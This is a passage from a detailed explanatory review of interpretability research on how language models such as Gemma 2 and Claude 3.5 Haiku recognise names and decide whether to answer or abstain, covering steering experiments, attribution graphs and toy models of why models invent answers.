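Even that value raised abstention by only 12 points, compared with 46 points in the repetition of the published test. The interventions differ in that the published one also pushes at the tokens after the name. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the abstention came from pushing just before the model starts its reply. An intervention there may directly affect the decision to answer, rather than acting through what the model computes about the name.

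Che and Li also swapped natural values between prompts. They paired 148 questions about known names with questions of the same kind about unknown names. The model abstained on 41 more of the unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 points. They then copied a feature's value from one question of each pair into the other and measured how much of that difference the copy produced or eliminated. If $A$ is the abstention rate, the share produced by giving a known name the value from an unknown one is

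$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{A(\text{known name, swapped value}) - A(\text{known name})}{A(\text{unknown name}) - A(\text{known name})}$$

A share of 1 would mean the feature's ordinary value is enough to make the model treat a known name like an unknown one. The reverse swap gives an unknown name the feature's value from a known one and measures how much abstention disappears.

| Swap | Unknown-name feature | Known-name feature |
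|---|---|---|
| Known name gets the value from an unknown one | 12% (5 of 41) | 5% (2 of 41) |
| Unknown name gets the value from a known one | 7% (3 of 41) | 20% (8 of 41) |

The largest change in the table came from giving an unknown name the value that the known-name feature has on a known name, which is the swap closest to the familiarity account. The model then abstained on about 8 fewer questions. But all four intervals include zero, and 148 pairs are too few to distinguish a modest effect from none.

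Their method can detect effects at natural values. In the same chat model, they found a direction that separates prompts instructing the model to answer from prompts instructing it to refuse. Moving the activation along that direction to its natural value for refusal raised refusals by 29 points on 100 prompts. An insensitive test alone is therefore unlikely to explain the name features' small effects.

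Steering shows that the later layers of the chat model turn a strong enough signal along the unknown-name direction into abstention. At its ordinary strength, though, this one feature appears to contribute little to abstention.

Abstention fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the direction, which seems to contradict this, but they removed it from the whole model, whereas Che and Li changed the feature at one layer and one token. Che and Li found a similar gap with their direction for instructed refusals. Removing it at one place lowered refusals by 5 or 6 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Removing a direction everywhere also eliminates anything else the model writes along it, including signals that arise while it composes the reply. Ferrando and colleagues' result therefore shows that abstention depends on something along that direction, but not that it comes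 from recognizing the name.

### The effect on recall

The unknown-name feature could raise abstention without affecting the model's retrieval of facts. In that case, the model would still retrieve LeBron James's birthplace but decline to state it. Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching and measurements of attention to test whether the feature also affects retrieval.

Activation patching compares two runs of the model. In their illustration, the "clean" prompt is "LeBron James joined the", which the model continues with "Lakers". The "corrupted" prompt is "Wilson Brown joined the", which it continues with "Warriors". The researchers copy an internal vector from the clean run into the same place in the corrupted run and let the model finish. They then compare the scores of the two answers, using

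$$R = \frac{\text{score(Lakers)} - \text{score(Warriors)} \text{ after patching}}{\text{score(Lakers)} - \text{score(Warriors)} \text{ in the clean run}}$$

In an invented example, "Lakers" leads by 4 in the clean run and trails by 1 in the corrupted run. If copying one vector gives "Lakers" a lead of 3, then $R = 3/4 = 0.75$, and that vector carries most of what the model needs to give the clean answer. Ferrando and colleagues made this measurement across layers and positions, and for the output of each attention head at the final position.

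Heads L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3 stood out across the four types of name. To see what they extract, the researchers looked at the tokens whose scores each head raises most. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both heads promote "reggae" and "Jamaican". The top tokens also include looser associations, such as "Niagara" for Leonard and "Lancaster" for the German city of Detmold.

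Both heads attend more to the last token of a name when the name is known. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector $q$, computed at the position that receives the information, with a key vector $k$ at each position it might read. For the final position $i$ and the name's last token $j$, the weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

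where $d_k$ is the length of the list of numbers in each key. The key at the name's last token depends on the residual stream there, which contains the known-name or unknown-name feature. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suspected that the features change the key and so make the name more or less attractive to the heads that extract facts.

To test this, they steered the features at the name's last token. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, even when the name was known. Turning up the known-name feature increased it. The effect was strongest in the heads that extract attributes. They also averaged over all later heads and compared each feature with ten random ones on 100 prompts. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

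| Model | Known-name feature raises attention | Unknown-name feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the top unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B, which best separated known from unknown names but barely lowered attention. The second-ranked feature passed 9 of its 10 comparisons, so the effect does occur in that model.

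The objection about strength applies less to these tests, because Ferrando and colleagues used $\alpha = 100$ for the Gemma models and 20 for Llama. Going by Che and Li's figure of 0.2825, a strength of 100 raises the unknown-name score in Gemma 2 2B by about 28. A score that started at the median for unknown names would reach roughly 33, close to the highest natural value. The increase is still extreme for a known name, but it is far smaller than the one in the abstention tests.

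If L18H5 and L20H3 attend less to "LeBron James", less of what the model has stored about him reaches the final position. When the model still answers, it must rely more on the wording of the question, which suggests a city but not which one. The unknown-name feature may therefore make the model both more likely to decline and less able to answer. For an obscure name about which the model has stored one or two facts, a wrongly active unknown-name feature could keep those facts from reaching the final position.

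The known-name feature has the opposite effect, which may lead the model to invent facts about an unfamiliar name. Attention heads that read more from a name's vector pass on whatever associations it has, even if it contains few facts. This might be how the model invented a baseball career for Wilson Brown, although Ferrando and colleagues did not trace the cause.

Their steering experiment measured how strongly the heads attended to names, not how many facts the model then got right. Che and Li provide a partial test of the feature's effect on recall, using pairs of names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". On 500 such pairs, the chat model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, and the known-name feature was also more active. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name's prompt into the other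 prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-name feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

So at natural values, the known-name feature does not account for the advantage of a familiar name. This is weaker evidence against an effect on attention than it may seem, because extra attention helps only if the vector contains the right fact. If "BFP4F" retrieves little about the game, attending more to it will not produce the answer. A better test would be to lower the known-name feature on the common name and check whether accuracy falls.

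### Asking the model whether it knows a name

Besides testing how the features affect abstention and recall, Ferrando and colleagues asked the model directly about its knowledge, with the question "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." and its equivalents for other names and types of entity. They measured the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" just before the answer. Because softmax is exponential, a difference of 2 makes "Yes" about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "No".

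Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the known-name feature on unknown names made it favour "Yes" slightly more, and steering with the unknown-name feature on known names made it favour "Yes" less. The comparison was a random feature at the same strength. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. Ferrando and colleagues describe the effect on expressed uncertainty as slight.

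The model's bias toward "Yes" limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. For unknown names, the model already favors the wrong answer, and the known-name feature moves it further in that direction, so the shift never makes the reply more accurate. A change in the score difference also does not necessarily change the word the model produces. The bias could come from the question's wording, since "Are you sure" may invite agreement whatever the name. Asking a question for which "No" means the model knows the name would help separate agreement from knowledge.

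Steering the features still has a weak effect on what the model explicitly says it knows, in addition to affecting whether it declines to answer. A model that declines a question about Wilson Brown might therefore still claim to know him.

### Did chat training reuse an existing signal?

The unknown-name feature came from the base model but raised abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism, and cite earlier studies that support the same idea for other behaviours. On this view, pretraining produces a signal for unfamiliar names, and chat training teaches the model to decline when the signal is strong.

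The inference is plausible because training could use an existing signal more easily than it could learn a new one. But many directions probably keep their meaning through further training, so a base model's direction can affect the chat model even if chat training did nothing in particular with it.

The study also lacks a comparison with the base model under the same steering. If turning up the unknown-name feature made the base model write that a player's birthplace is unknown, the link between unfamiliarity and admitting ignorance would predate chat training, which might only have strengthened it. If the base model kept guessing cities, the link probably came from chat training. Experiments on the training stage provide more direct evidence on this question.

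Che and Li found that swapping the unknown-name feature's natural values between known and unknown names hardly changes abstention. Chat training may have attached abstention to a broader signal of unfamiliarity, of which this feature is one part. They tested such a signal by subtracting the average vector for known names from the average for unknown names, then swapping values along the resulting direction. In Gemma 2 2B, giving unknown names the value from known ones eliminated 61% of the difference in abstention, compared with 7% for the feature alone. Giving known names the value from unknown ones produced only 27% of the difference.

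Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse. Giving known names the value from unknown ones produced 89% of the difference, but giving unknown names the value from known ones eliminated only 7%. Che and Li suggest that later parts of Llama may compensate when the signal is missing at one token. In both models the broader direction influences abstention at natural values, but neither model's behaviour fits a single signal that is both sufficient and necessary.

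Che and Li computed these averages in the chat models, so the results don't show whether the base models already had the same direction. Computing the averages in the base models and repeating the swaps with them in the chat models would test whether the chat models reuse a direction from the base models, at the strengths that occur in ordinary use.

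## The default "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The experiments on Gemma 2 changed a feature and then looked at the reply. They show little about the steps in between, because nobody traced how the features for familiar and unfamiliar names affect other features before the model declines to answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that try to trace such steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One of its case studies compares questions about Michael Jordan with questions about Michael Batkin, an athlete invented for the study.

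### Replacing the MLP layers with readable parts

A sparse autoencoder doesn't describe how the model computed a vector, so it can't show whether one feature caused another. A transcoder addresses this problem because it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths there are

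$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

and the transcoder's imitation of that layer's MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the directions that features from layer $\ell'$ write into layer $\ell$. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both reconstruction error and active features, with both penalties summed over all layers.

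A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature write to many layers. This shortens the chains that researchers have to read, because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the counterpart of Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features from the first layer. However, the original model does go through the repeated steps, so the cross-layer transcoder may reach the same result by a different route.

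The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a noticeable part of what the MLP layers compute.

Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test tokens. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a stand-in that differs from the original half the time can't explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original model on the prompt they want to study and correct the replacement in two ways:

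- They add the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation back in, as a fixed error term at every layer and token position.
- They freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run, together with the factors that rescale vectors between layers.

The corrected version, called the local replacement model, produces exactly the same output as the original model on that one prompt. Because the researchers build it to match, the agreement is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, and they can respond differently once someone changes a feature.

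### From features to an attribution graph

With attention and rescaling frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. Doubling the strength of the source doubles what it contributes to the score of the target. Ameisen and colleagues use this to draw an attribution graph for one prompt and one output. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

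$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\ell} \cdot J^{\ell} e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes into layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ carries the reading direction back from the target's layer to layer $\ell$, through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. If both features are at the same token and no attention head is involved, $J^{\ell}$ leaves the reading direction unchanged and the sum consists of plain dot products.

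Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "known answer" feature writes $(-1, 0)$ into one layer and $(-1, 1)$ into the next, and that a "can't answer" feature reads the direction $(3, 1)$. The dot products are −3 and −2, which sum to −5. If the "known answer" feature has a strength of 2, the edge between the two features is 2 × −5 = −10. The negative sign means that the "known answer" feature inhibits the "can't answer" feature.

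The incoming edges of a feature sum to its score before the JumpReLU threshold, so the graph accounts for the whole score within the local replacement model. Some of those edges come from error terms, which have no incoming edges and no interpretation. The graph also includes what an attention head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. Ferrando and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, the known-name and unknown-name features change how much later heads attend to a name. An attribution graph would miss an effect of that kind in Claude.

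A complete graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. To find the parts that matter, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges so that those entering any one node add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature supplies 0.1 of the direct input to the output "basketball". It also supplies 0.5 of the input to a feature for basketball, which supplies 0.6 of the input to the output. The "Michael Jordan" feature's total influence on the output is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4$. With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about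 500.

Researchers then read the texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features with similar roles by hand. In the 18-layer model, the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main routes to "basketball", which the model gave a probability of 65%. Features for "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general. Features for Jordan and other celebrities activate basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the score of "basketball" and affected the other group less, as expected of parallel routes.

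### Checking a graph against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it yields only hypotheses about Claude. To test one, researchers return to the original model and multiply the activation of a group of features by a chosen factor. They calculate how this changes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, fix those outputs at the new values, and run the remaining layers. Fixing the outputs avoids counting an effect twice, since what a feature writes into layer 2 may already cause part of what it would write into layer 3.

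The procedure guarantees part of the result, because within the held layers the direct effect of one feature on another repeats the weights that went into the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. They also settled the labels and groups before measuring any interventions, so they could not regroup the features to fit the results. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several end layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

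Anthropic's researchers also checked the graphs across 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the results increasingly diverged over successive layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring features than about long chains. Anthropic has since released an open-source library for finding circuits, which makes it easier for others to try the method.

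### An invented athlete, with and without the chat format

Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with pickleball and explains that it is a paddle sport. Pretraining rewards this kind of guess. When a chat user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer, the model instead apologises at some length and says it can't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

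Lindsey and colleagues describe the plain-text case as the model "operating as a base model", but the same chat-trained network is used in both cases and only the input differs. Chat training evidently left the network able to guess, since it still does so when the text does not look like a conversation. The inputs differ in wording as well as format, since one is an unfinished sentence and the other is a question. Putting the unfinished sentence into a chat, or the question into plain text, would show how much of the change comes from the format alone.

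To explain the apology, Lindsey and colleagues traced back from its first token, "I". The graph contains two competing routes. On one, sports-related features activate features that raise the scores of sports' names. On the other, a group of "can't answer" features raises the score of "I". They chose this label because the features are active in texts where an assistant corrects or questions the premise of a user's question, or says it has too little information. The group therefore covers somewhat more than abstention.

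Two groups of features activate the "can't answer" group. The first is active on chat prompts in general. The second, the "unknown name" features, receives input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a generic feature for first names. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this second group may also be active by default whenever a name appears.

The label "unknown name" is less certain than it sounds. According to a figure caption in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, these features are consistently active on last names, and the researchers gave them the label because of their place in the circuit. Ferrando and colleagues tested their unknown-name features on thousands of names that their model could or could not recall facts about. Without a similar test of Claude's features, the evidence that the group marks unfamiliarity comes mainly from the Batkin and Jordan graphs.

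Lindsey and colleagues write that the apology route outweighs the sports route. The model gave "I", the start of the apology, a probability of 99.7%, while chess, the only sport among the five most likely openings, got 0.01%. The apology was thus about 10,000 times as probable, a lead of about 9.2 in the scores before softmax.

### Why the model answers about Michael Jordan

If the apology route is active by default, something has to suppress it when the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues expected features for well-known subjects to do this, and tested the idea by asking the same question about Michael Jordan. The model replies "Basketball".

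An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so it could not test the hypothesis, which concerns features that are inactive because others suppress them. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and nearly all of them are irrelevant. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about known and unknown subjects and focusing on features that were active on at least one of the prompts. They could then add the "can't answer" features to the Jordan graph and trace back from them.

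All of these features were inactive on the Jordan question or weaker than on the Batkin question. Features related to Michael Jordan inhibited them directly and also activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group as well. The known-answer and known-entity features are active when a user asks about people or things the assistant is likely to know about, and Lindsey and colleagues consider them similar to the known-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found.

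The published activations for the two questions differ in degree. Each group's strength is a percentage of its highest value on the two unmodified prompts. On the Jordan question, the "known answer" group is at 100%, and the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups are both at 10% or less. On the Batkin question, those two groups are at 100%, but the "known answer" group is still at 28%. So an invented name partly activates the group that normally permits an answer, and whether the model answers must depend on the balance between the groups.

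In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues describe signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits that let the model know the extent of its own knowledge. The comparison is not enough to establish this because, as in the Gemma study, the groups could be responding to fame or to how predictable a name is.

The model has learned both Jordan's name and his sport, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two activates the "known answer" group. A question about papers by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is a better test.

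### Turning the groups up and down

Lindsey and colleagues changed the activation of each of the three groups in both prompts. Each push in the table is a multiple of a baseline activation, and a negative push drives the group's activation below zero. The percentages are probabilities for the first token of the reply, where "I" is the start of an apology.

| Question about | Change | Likeliest openings |
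|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" 99.7%, chess 0.01% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7%, "Unknown" 4% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, "I" 9%, cricket 5% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" −20× | Chess 88%, soccer 2%, hockey 2%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" +20× | "I" 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
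| Jordan | "Known answer" −20× | An opening that leads to words such as "Hypothetical" 91%, "No" 5%, "None" 2% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" +20× | Basketball 99%, football 0.4% |

All three changes to the Batkin question made the model invent a sport. The result for the "known answer" group, which is normally active for familiar subjects, is the most relevant to invented answers. Strengthening this group was enough to make the model give a confident falsehood instead of an apology, and it took the smallest adjustment in the table. It also reduced the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups to about a third of their strength or less.

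Chess came first every time, although Lindsey and colleagues call the choice of sport seemingly random. It was also the only sport among the most likely openings before any change. The sports route had therefore already ranked the sports, but the apology kept that ranking out of the reply. This fits two parallel routes better than a single decision that stops the model from considering an answer.

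The changes to the Jordan question gave less clear results. Turning up "can't answer" made an apology the most likely reply, but basketball kept a third of the probability. Turning down "known answer" should have released the default response, and one of the two suppressed groups did rise to three times its strength on the Batkin question. But the usual apology was not among the most likely openings. Instead, words such as "Hypothetical", "Underspecified" and "Playoffs" became more likely. The first two express doubt about the question, but "Playoffs" looks more like a confused attempt to answer it.

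When "unknown name" was turned up, the model still answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" group stayed at about the same level. According to the figure, no increase in "unknown name" produced an apology before the model broke down. If the inputs simply added up, a large enough increase should eventually outweigh the inhibition from Jordan's fame. Either the link from "unknown name" to "can't answer" is weaker than the Batkin graph suggests, or something on the Jordan question blocks it. This is the reverse of the Gemma results, in which turning up the unknown-name feature caused abstention and turning up the known-name feature changed little.

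Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the pushes were large compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. They conclude that the features and connections they found capture "only a part of the story". Ameisen and colleagues similarly suspect that they needed large pushes throughout their work because an intervention reaches only part of the mechanism, even when a group of features plays the expected role. In one of their acronym tests, reversing the sign of a group that contained a single feature barely changed the output, but pushing it to −5 times its original strength did change it.

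The replies are some evidence that such large pushes do not simply disrupt the model. After the changes to the Batkin question, the model mostly named sports, which would be unlikely if it had broken down generally. The failed test with "unknown name" also serves as a rough, unplanned control, because a 20-fold push to that group left the answer about Jordan intact. It is rough because groups differ in how many features they contain and how strongly those features act on others. The published tests on these two questions include no pushes to random groups of features, and no swaps of natural values between the prompts like those Che and Li made in Gemma. They therefore do not measure how much the groups contribute at their ordinary strengths.

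### What "default" means here

In this account, the "can't answer" features are a default because they receive positive input whenever the text has the form of a chat, whatever the user asks, and become active unless other features inhibit them strongly enough. This doesn't imply that Claude declines most questions. It also doesn't imply that the model first settles on an apology and then changes course, because the positive input and the inhibition compete in a single pass through the layers, before the first token of the reply.

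Alternatively, unfamiliarity may trigger the apology, with the chat format contributing nothing by itself. The two accounts are hard to tell apart, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose "can't answer" features become active when their inputs add up to more than 1. In the default account, the chat format contributes 6, "unknown name" contributes 4 and "known answer" contributes −10. In the trigger account, these contributions are 0, 10 and −10.

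| Active inputs | Sum in the default account | Sum in the trigger account |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format and "unknown name", as for Batkin | 10 | 10 |
| Chat format and "known answer", as for Jordan | −4 | −10 |
| Chat format only | 6 | 0 |

Both accounts predict an apology for Batkin and an answer for Jordan. They disagree only when neither name group is active. The default account then predicts that the "can't answer" features are active, while the trigger account predicts that they are inactive.

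The main evidence for the default account is that the general chat features connect directly to the "can't answer" group in the Batkin graph. The inhibiting effect of the "known answer" group also fits this account, because an inhibiting signal is useful only if there is something to inhibit. But the trigger account allows for inhibition too, so the interventions cannot show which account is correct.

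The closest test of the two accounts turned "unknown name" down to −20 times its strength on the Batkin question, which reduced the "can't answer" group to 7%. A default should survive the loss of the unfamiliarity signal, but this test went far beyond removing the signal, so the drop does not rule out the default account. With the invented numbers for that account, the test would add $-20 \times 4 = -80$ to the sum, enough to turn the group off whatever the chat format contributes. Setting "unknown name" to exactly zero would separate the accounts, because the sum would then be 6 under the default account and 0 under the trigger account.

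Lindsey and colleagues say their graph suggests that the default applies to any chat prompt, a claim that goes well beyond the two questions about athletes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as successes that prove certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, without guaranteeing that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They also report that when a user asks for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model apologizes, and that the apology depends on a very similar circuit. This extends the finding to a real but little-known person and a different kind of question, though the question is still about a name.

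Chat prompts that involve no name and no fact would be a more informative test of whether the "can't answer" features are active by default. When a user greets the assistant or asks for a poem about rain, the assistant replies without an apology, and the prompt contains no familiar person or place to inhibit these features. If the features were active on such prompts but too weak to affect the reply, that would considerably support the default account. If they were inactive, either another signal would have to be suppressing them or the default would be limited to questions of fact.

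## The Karpathy question: a familiar name and an invented answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a sport for Michael Batkin only after researchers had changed its activations, but it gave a false answer about Andrej Karpathy without any interference. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name one paper written by Karpathy, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper about the image-recognition network AlexNet. Karpathy was not an author. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, credits the network to Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who developed it at the University of Toronto in 2012.

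The model apologized when Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Josh Batson, but it gave a title when they asked for one by Karpathy. They suggest that the Karpathy answer was a "misfire" in which the model recognized his name, and this switched off the default apology even though the model did not know a title.

### Inside the two answers

On the Batson question, as on the Batkin one, the "can't answer" group is active and none of the "known answer" features from the Michael Jordan question are active. On the Karpathy question, several of those features are active, though more weakly than on the Jordan question, and they inhibit both the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups.

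The researchers then turned the "known answer" group up for Batson and down for Karpathy.

| Question about | Push on "known answer" | Reply, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Batson | None | Cannot confidently name a paper |
| Batson | +5× | He has written several papers, but no title comes with certainty |
| Batson | +15× | He is an American author, famous for "The Batson Principle", on ethics in business |
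| Karpathy | None | The AlexNet paper |
| Karpathy | Strongly negative, up to −10× | Cannot name a specific paper without more context |

Larger pushes had larger effects. At +5×, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups were both at 10% or less of their reference level, and the model described Batson vaguely without inventing a title. At +15×, both groups were at zero and the model made up a book. For Karpathy, both groups started at 16% or less. A push of −5× raised one to 32% and the other to 63%, and a push of −10× raised them to 57% and 80%.

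The reply in the last row is an odd kind of abstention because it gives no title but doesn't indicate that the model lacks one. It describes Karpathy as the author of numerous influential papers and includes a question about which area interests the user.

### Why it answered, and why it chose that paper

The misfire account explains why the model began its reply with an answer instead of an apology, but not why it named the AlexNet paper. Lindsey and colleagues treat that choice as less puzzling. The model associates Karpathy with deep learning, and the AlexNet paper is one of the field's best-known papers, so it is a plausible guess once the model has started to answer.

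Other research supports the idea that a model can be pushed to start answering without gaining the knowledge to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) steered the open model Qwen3-1.7B along a direction that separates abstentions from wrong answers. Steering towards abstention turned most invented answers into replies that opened like abstentions. Steering the other way turned most abstentions into invented answers but left originally correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it.

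When Kazei forced replies to open like an abstention, only about a third ended as one. The rest went back to giving an answer, so the opening doesn't fully determine what follows. Forcing only the opening words, without changing the model's activations, gave the same rate of abstention.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes an error similar to choosing the AlexNet paper. Given a description of Elon Ganor, an entrepreneur and photo artist, the model answers "Elon Musk". The attributes in the prompt activate associations with the far more famous entrepreneur, which grow stronger through the layers until the wrong name dominates the prediction. Similarly, "Karpathy" and "paper" may activate associations with deep learning that make the field's most famous titles more likely than those of papers he wrote.

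The invented Batson book also fits this division. Turning up "known answer" made the model more likely to name a work, but it seems to have had little information about Batson to guide its choice. The book had nothing to do with Batson's field, whereas the guess about Karpathy was at least close to Karpathy's field.

### A toy model of the misfire

A calculation with invented numbers shows how recognizing a name can cause this error. Let $r$ be how strongly the model recognizes the name and $k$ how much of the requested fact it can recall, both between 0 and 1. Unfamiliarity is $1 - r$. The push to abstain has the same weights as in the earlier calculation for the default account, which are 6 for the chat format, 4 for unfamiliarity and −10 for recognition.

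$$N = 6 + 4(1 - r) - 10r = 10 - 14r$$

The push to answer has two parts. The question's wording contributes 2, because it favors answers of the right type, and a fully recalled fact contributes 5.

$$A = 2 + 5k$$

The model answers if $A$ is greater than $N$ and abstains otherwise.

| Question | $r$ | $k$ | Push to abstain | Push to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date of Wilson Brown, who does not exist | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | Abstains, correctly |
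| Michael Jordan's sport | 1 | 1 | −4 | 7 | Answers correctly |
| Attendance at Jordan's fourteenth game | 1 | 0 | −4 | 2 | Invents a number |
| Paper by a fairly familiar author, none recalled | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | Invents a title |
| Birthplace of an obscure person, memorized | 0.1 | 1 | 8.6 | 7 | Abstains, wrongly |

The push to abstain is the same for both Jordan questions because it depends only on the name. The missing attendance figure lowers the push to answer from 7 to 2, but the misfire occurs because even 2 is enough once recognition has removed the push to abstain. The wording of the question then leads the model to give an answer of the right type, in this case a number.

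In the last row, the model makes the opposite error. It has the fact about the obscure person but barely recognizes the name, so it defaults to not answering.

With these weights, a model that lacks the fact answers anyway if $r$ is above $8/14$, or about 0.57. A model that has the fact abstains if $r$ is below $3/14$, or about 0.21. Having the fact determines whether the model answers only when $r$ is between these values. Raising the constant push from 6 to 12 eliminates invented answers, but the model then withholds every fact about a name with $r$ below about 0.64. Developers can't eliminate both errors by adjusting only the strength of the default, because reducing one increases the other.

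Both errors would disappear if the push to abstain depended on $k$ instead of $r$, so that only recall of the requested fact could suppress it. Signals at a name can depend only on the name and the words before it. In the Karpathy question, the request for a paper comes before the name, so the features at his name could have responded to whether the model could recall one of his papers. If the misfire account is right, they responded mainly to the name.

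Models do sometimes abstain on subjects they know. In a comparison in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Gemma-4-12B abstained in all five sampled replies for 7 of the 42 athletes that the study classed as known, compared with 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 real but unknown ones. These figures don't show whether weak recognition caused the 7 errors. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that systems that let a model answer only when a name seems familiar would be less useful to people who ask about obscure subjects, because they abstain more often on those subjects.

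The toy model is much easier to steer than Claude. For the fairly familiar author, lowering $r$ from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the push to abstain to 3, which is enough to make the toy model abstain. To make Claude abstain, Lindsey and colleagues had to drive the "known answer" group far below zero. The real circuit must therefore contain other influences that favor an answer about Karpathy.

### Testing the argument

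The case for a misfire on the Karpathy question depends on five claims:

1. The model could not recall a paper by Karpathy.
2. It recognized his name, and this activated the "known answer" features.
3. Those features inhibited the "can't answer" group.
4. Without them, the model would have abstained.
5. The same thing happens in other invented answers.

The claim that the model could not recall a paper by Karpathy is doubtful. In one of the longer replies published with the interventions, the model attributes the AlexNet paper to Karpathy, Krizhevsky and Hinton, then corrects this by listing Krizhevsky and Hinton as the main authors. It then gives *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* as a paper more closely associated with Karpathy. That paper is real, and its only authors are Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2015). The model must therefore have stored at least one correct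 title, since changing the "known answer" group could hardly have supplied a title the model had never learned.

The correction is partly wrong. The model places the AlexNet paper before Karpathy's time at Stanford, but Karpathy lists his doctorate there as 2011 to 2015 on his old university web page, and AlexNet dates from 2012. The model also leaves out Sutskever, a co-author. So it had some correct information about Karpathy, mixed with mistakes, rather than none.

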